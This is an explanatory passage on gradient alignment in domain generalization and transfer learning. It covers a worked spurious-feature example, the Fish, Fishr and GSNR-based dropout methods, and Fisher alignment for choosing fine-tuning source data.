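They also found that, in models trained from scratch, gradual unfreezing brought mini-batch gradients closer to the full gradient early in training. They suggest that this alignment helps the model learn less from spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. However, a spurious feature can also produce very high alignment.

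### When the training data share a shortcut

Suppose a linear model learns to tell cows (label y = 1) from camels (y = −1), starting from zero weights under squared loss. The first feature, the animal's shape, equals y. The second, the background, equals 2y, because every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel in a desert. Each input is then y(1, 2), and each example's gradient is −r(1, 2), where r is the size of the prediction error.

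All the gradients are identical, so alpha is 1, the highest possible value. Training ends with a weight of 0.2 on shape and 0.4 on background, and the model fits every training example. If new photographs have the backgrounds reversed, the inputs are y(1, −2) and the output is (0.2 − 0.8)y = −0.6y, which is wrong every time.

At the start of training, the gradient on the new photographs is −(1, −2). Its inner product with the training gradient is 1 − 4 = −3, so even the first training step raises the loss on the new photographs. This can't be detected from the training gradients alone. They would still agree perfectly if the training photographs came from two countries, provided the same backgrounds went with the same animals in both.

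A second training domain reveals the problem only if its backgrounds are different. If its animals stand on grass or sand at random, its average gradient at the start is −(1, 0), and the cosine between the two domains' average gradients is 0.45 instead of 1. In this example, ordinary training on both domains would also learn the right weights, because only 1 and 0 fit all the examples. Gradient measures are more useful when the reliable feature fits the training data less well than the shortcuts do.

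### Aligning gradients across domains

Domain generalization methods train on several domains and aim to do well on an unseen one. Some change training so that the domains' gradients agree, which tests whether agreement causes better transfer. IGA penalizes |G₁ − G₂|², where G₁ and G₂ are the average gradients in two domains. AND-mask sets a gradient entry to zero if its sign differs from the sign in most other domains.

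*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) argues that a model whose predictions are causally invariant has matching gradients in every domain, so matching the gradients during training encourages invariance. This can fail when the training domains are too similar. In the cow example, if both domains have the same backgrounds, their gradients match throughout training even though the model relies mainly on the background.

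Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, aim to make the inner product G₁·G₂ large. Doing this directly requires second derivatives, so they propose a simpler algorithm called Fish:

1. Copy the network, and take one gradient step of size α on a batch from each domain in turn.
2. Move the original network part of the way towards the copy.

The order of the steps produces the effect. After a step on domain 1, the gradient on domain 2 has changed from G₂ to about G₂ − αH₂G₁, where H₂ is the Hessian on domain 2. The copy therefore ends at about

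θ − α(G₁ + G₂) + α²H₂G₁

Averaging over both orders turns the last term into ½α²(H₂G₁ + H₁G₂). This is ½α² times the gradient of G₁·G₂, so Fish raises the inner product without computing a second derivative.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a linear model. One feature is 93% accurate in every domain, but each of the two training domains also has a shortcut feature that is 97% accurate there and useless elsewhere. Ordinary training reaches 97% accuracy on the training domains but 57% on a third domain. Fish learns the feature that transfers and reaches 93% on both the training domains and the third.

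The advantage is harder to establish on real data. DomainBed, a benchmark by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, controls how researchers choose models and limits how much they can tune them. Shi and colleagues report competitive results for Fish on it. But *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) reports that no existing method had shown a systematic benefit over ordinary training under controlled protocols, and that AND-mask performed poorly on DomainBed's real datasets.

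Fishr, the method proposed by Ramé and colleagues, matches the variances of per-example gradients across domains instead of their means. For each domain e, it computes a vector v_e of the variance of each gradient entry over the domain's examples, usually for the last layer only. The penalty is the average of |v_e − v̄|² over the domains, where v̄ is the mean of these vectors. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr was the only method to beat ordinary training consistently on all five real datasets in DomainBed.

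Ramé and colleagues justify the penalty through curvature. If a direction has curvature 0.1 in one domain and 10 in another, a move that adds 0.01 to the first domain's loss adds 1 to the second's. Solutions are more consistent across domains if the curvatures match, and Ramé and colleagues use the gradient variance to approximate the diagonal of the Hessian H. This approximation is doubtful in general because the variance, like C, can be far from H.

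The Fishr paper also gives a simpler reason why the method may work. Gradients tend to be larger where the loss is higher, so matching their variances across domains also brings the domains' losses closer together. For the bias terms of the last layer, the penalty directly compares the domains' mean squared errors.

Fishr's results show that gradient statistics can help with shifted data, but they provide little evidence about coherence. The penalty requires only that the amount of disagreement between examples be the same in each domain, so it does not reward agreement. If the backgrounds in the cow example are the same in both training domains, the variances are zero in both, and so is the penalty.

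### Switching off the most consistent signals

Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, start from the theory that links a high GSNR to a small generalization gap, but they switch off the parts of the network with the highest GSNR during training. The reasoning is that the most consistent signal in the training domains may be a shortcut, and that a network without access to it has to learn other features too. Litman and Guo's rule does roughly the opposite and updates only parameters with a high GSNR.

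They tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The table shows average accuracy for a ResNet-18 with four ways of switching parts off. RSC is an earlier method that drops the features with the largest gradients.

| Method | Random choice | Largest gradients | Highest GSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
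| Dropout | 79.88% | 83.01% | 83.96% |
| DropBlock | 79.2% | 83.15% | 84.43% |
| SpatialDropout | 80.65% | 83.22% | 83.31% |
| RSC | 81.73% | 83.90% | 84.38% |

Most of the improvement comes from targeting influential features at all. Choosing them by GSNR instead of gradient size adds 0.1 to 1.3 points. The full method, which also learns how much to drop in each block of layers, reached 85.84%.

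Training with Michalkiewicz and colleagues' method gave higher average gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) and stiffness than training without it, as the theory predicts for a network that generalizes better. They compute GSNR within each batch, so it does not measure agreement between domains. They also ran the classification experiments in RSC's code, not under DomainBed's protocol. On Office-Home, their method reached 65.28% accuracy, compared with 63.12% for RSC, but two other published methods were more accurate.

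### Choosing source data by Fisher alignment

Transfer also depends on the source data. In 2019, Alessandro Achille and colleagues introduced Task2Vec, which represents each task by the diagonal of a Fisher matrix. Tasks with similar diagonals are sensitive to the same parameters.

The diagonal of the Fisher information matrix omits interactions between parameters. Suppose every gradient is (1, 1) in one task and (1, −1) in another. The average outer product of the gradients has the diagonal (1, 1) in both tasks, so comparing diagonals can't distinguish them, even though their gradients are orthogonal.

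In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) compares whole matrices. The Fisher alignment of two tasks is the cosine between their matrices, flattened into vectors. Its numerator is the average of (g·g′)² over pairs of examples, with g from one task and g′ from the other, so the alignment is 0 for the two tasks above. Sweeney uses the true labels, so the matrices are C, not F.

The method covers only the output layer of a language model, where each gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and its error e, the predicted probabilities minus the correct token. The squared inner product therefore splits into two factors:

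(g·g′)² = (a·a′)²(e·e′)²

Two tasks align only if the model's activations and its errors are both similar. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, storing the average outer product of the errors alone would take about 61 GiB per task. Sweeney avoids this with random projections. If e and e′ are the error vectors for two examples and s is a vector of random signs, the product (s·e)(s·e′) has an expected value of e·e′. For each example, Sweeney multiplies two such projections of e by two of the activation vector a, then averages the results over the task's examples to get one number. A list of 4,096 such numbers per task takes 16 KB and is enough to estimate the alignment between any two tasks.

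In the main test, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on text from 100 domains. For each target domain, Sweeney used every measure to predict which of 24 candidate sources would lower the target's loss most.

A second test changed only the answer words. The model answered the same questions with Yes and No, True and False, or other pairs, so its activations just before the answer were identical in every version and only the errors differed.

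| Measure | Best source found, text domains | Share of best possible gain | Best source found, answer words | Share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher alignment | 45.7% | 98.4% | 66.7% | 95.7% |
| Errors only | 41.3% | 97.7% | 72.2% | 100% |
| Activations only | 46.3% | 98.4% | 20% | Not reported |
| Random choice | 4.2% | 14.8% | 20% | Not reported |

Fisher alignment chose good sources in both tests, but a simpler measure did at least as well in each. Comparing activations alone was enough on ordinary text. When only the answer words changed, comparing errors alone was slightly better, though only by three of 54 choices. The argument for using Fisher alignment is that a user may not know in advance whether activations or errors matter. It also did better than activations on nine sets of molecules written as text, where its correlation with the reduction in loss was 0.53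 and the correlation for activations was not statistically significant.

Unlike ordinary gradient coherence, Fisher alignment squares the inner product, so two tasks with exactly opposite gradients have an alignment of 1, although a step on either one raises the loss on the other. The answer-word test may hide this problem. Its pairs include both Yes/No and the reversed No/Yes. Training on reversed answers teaches the model to get the questions wrong, but it also teaches the model to reply with one of those two words, which can lower the loss over the full vocabulary. A source that scores well in this test might therefore improve the form of the model's answers without making more of them correct. Kim and colleagues' finding that answer format dominates gradient similarity raises the same concern.
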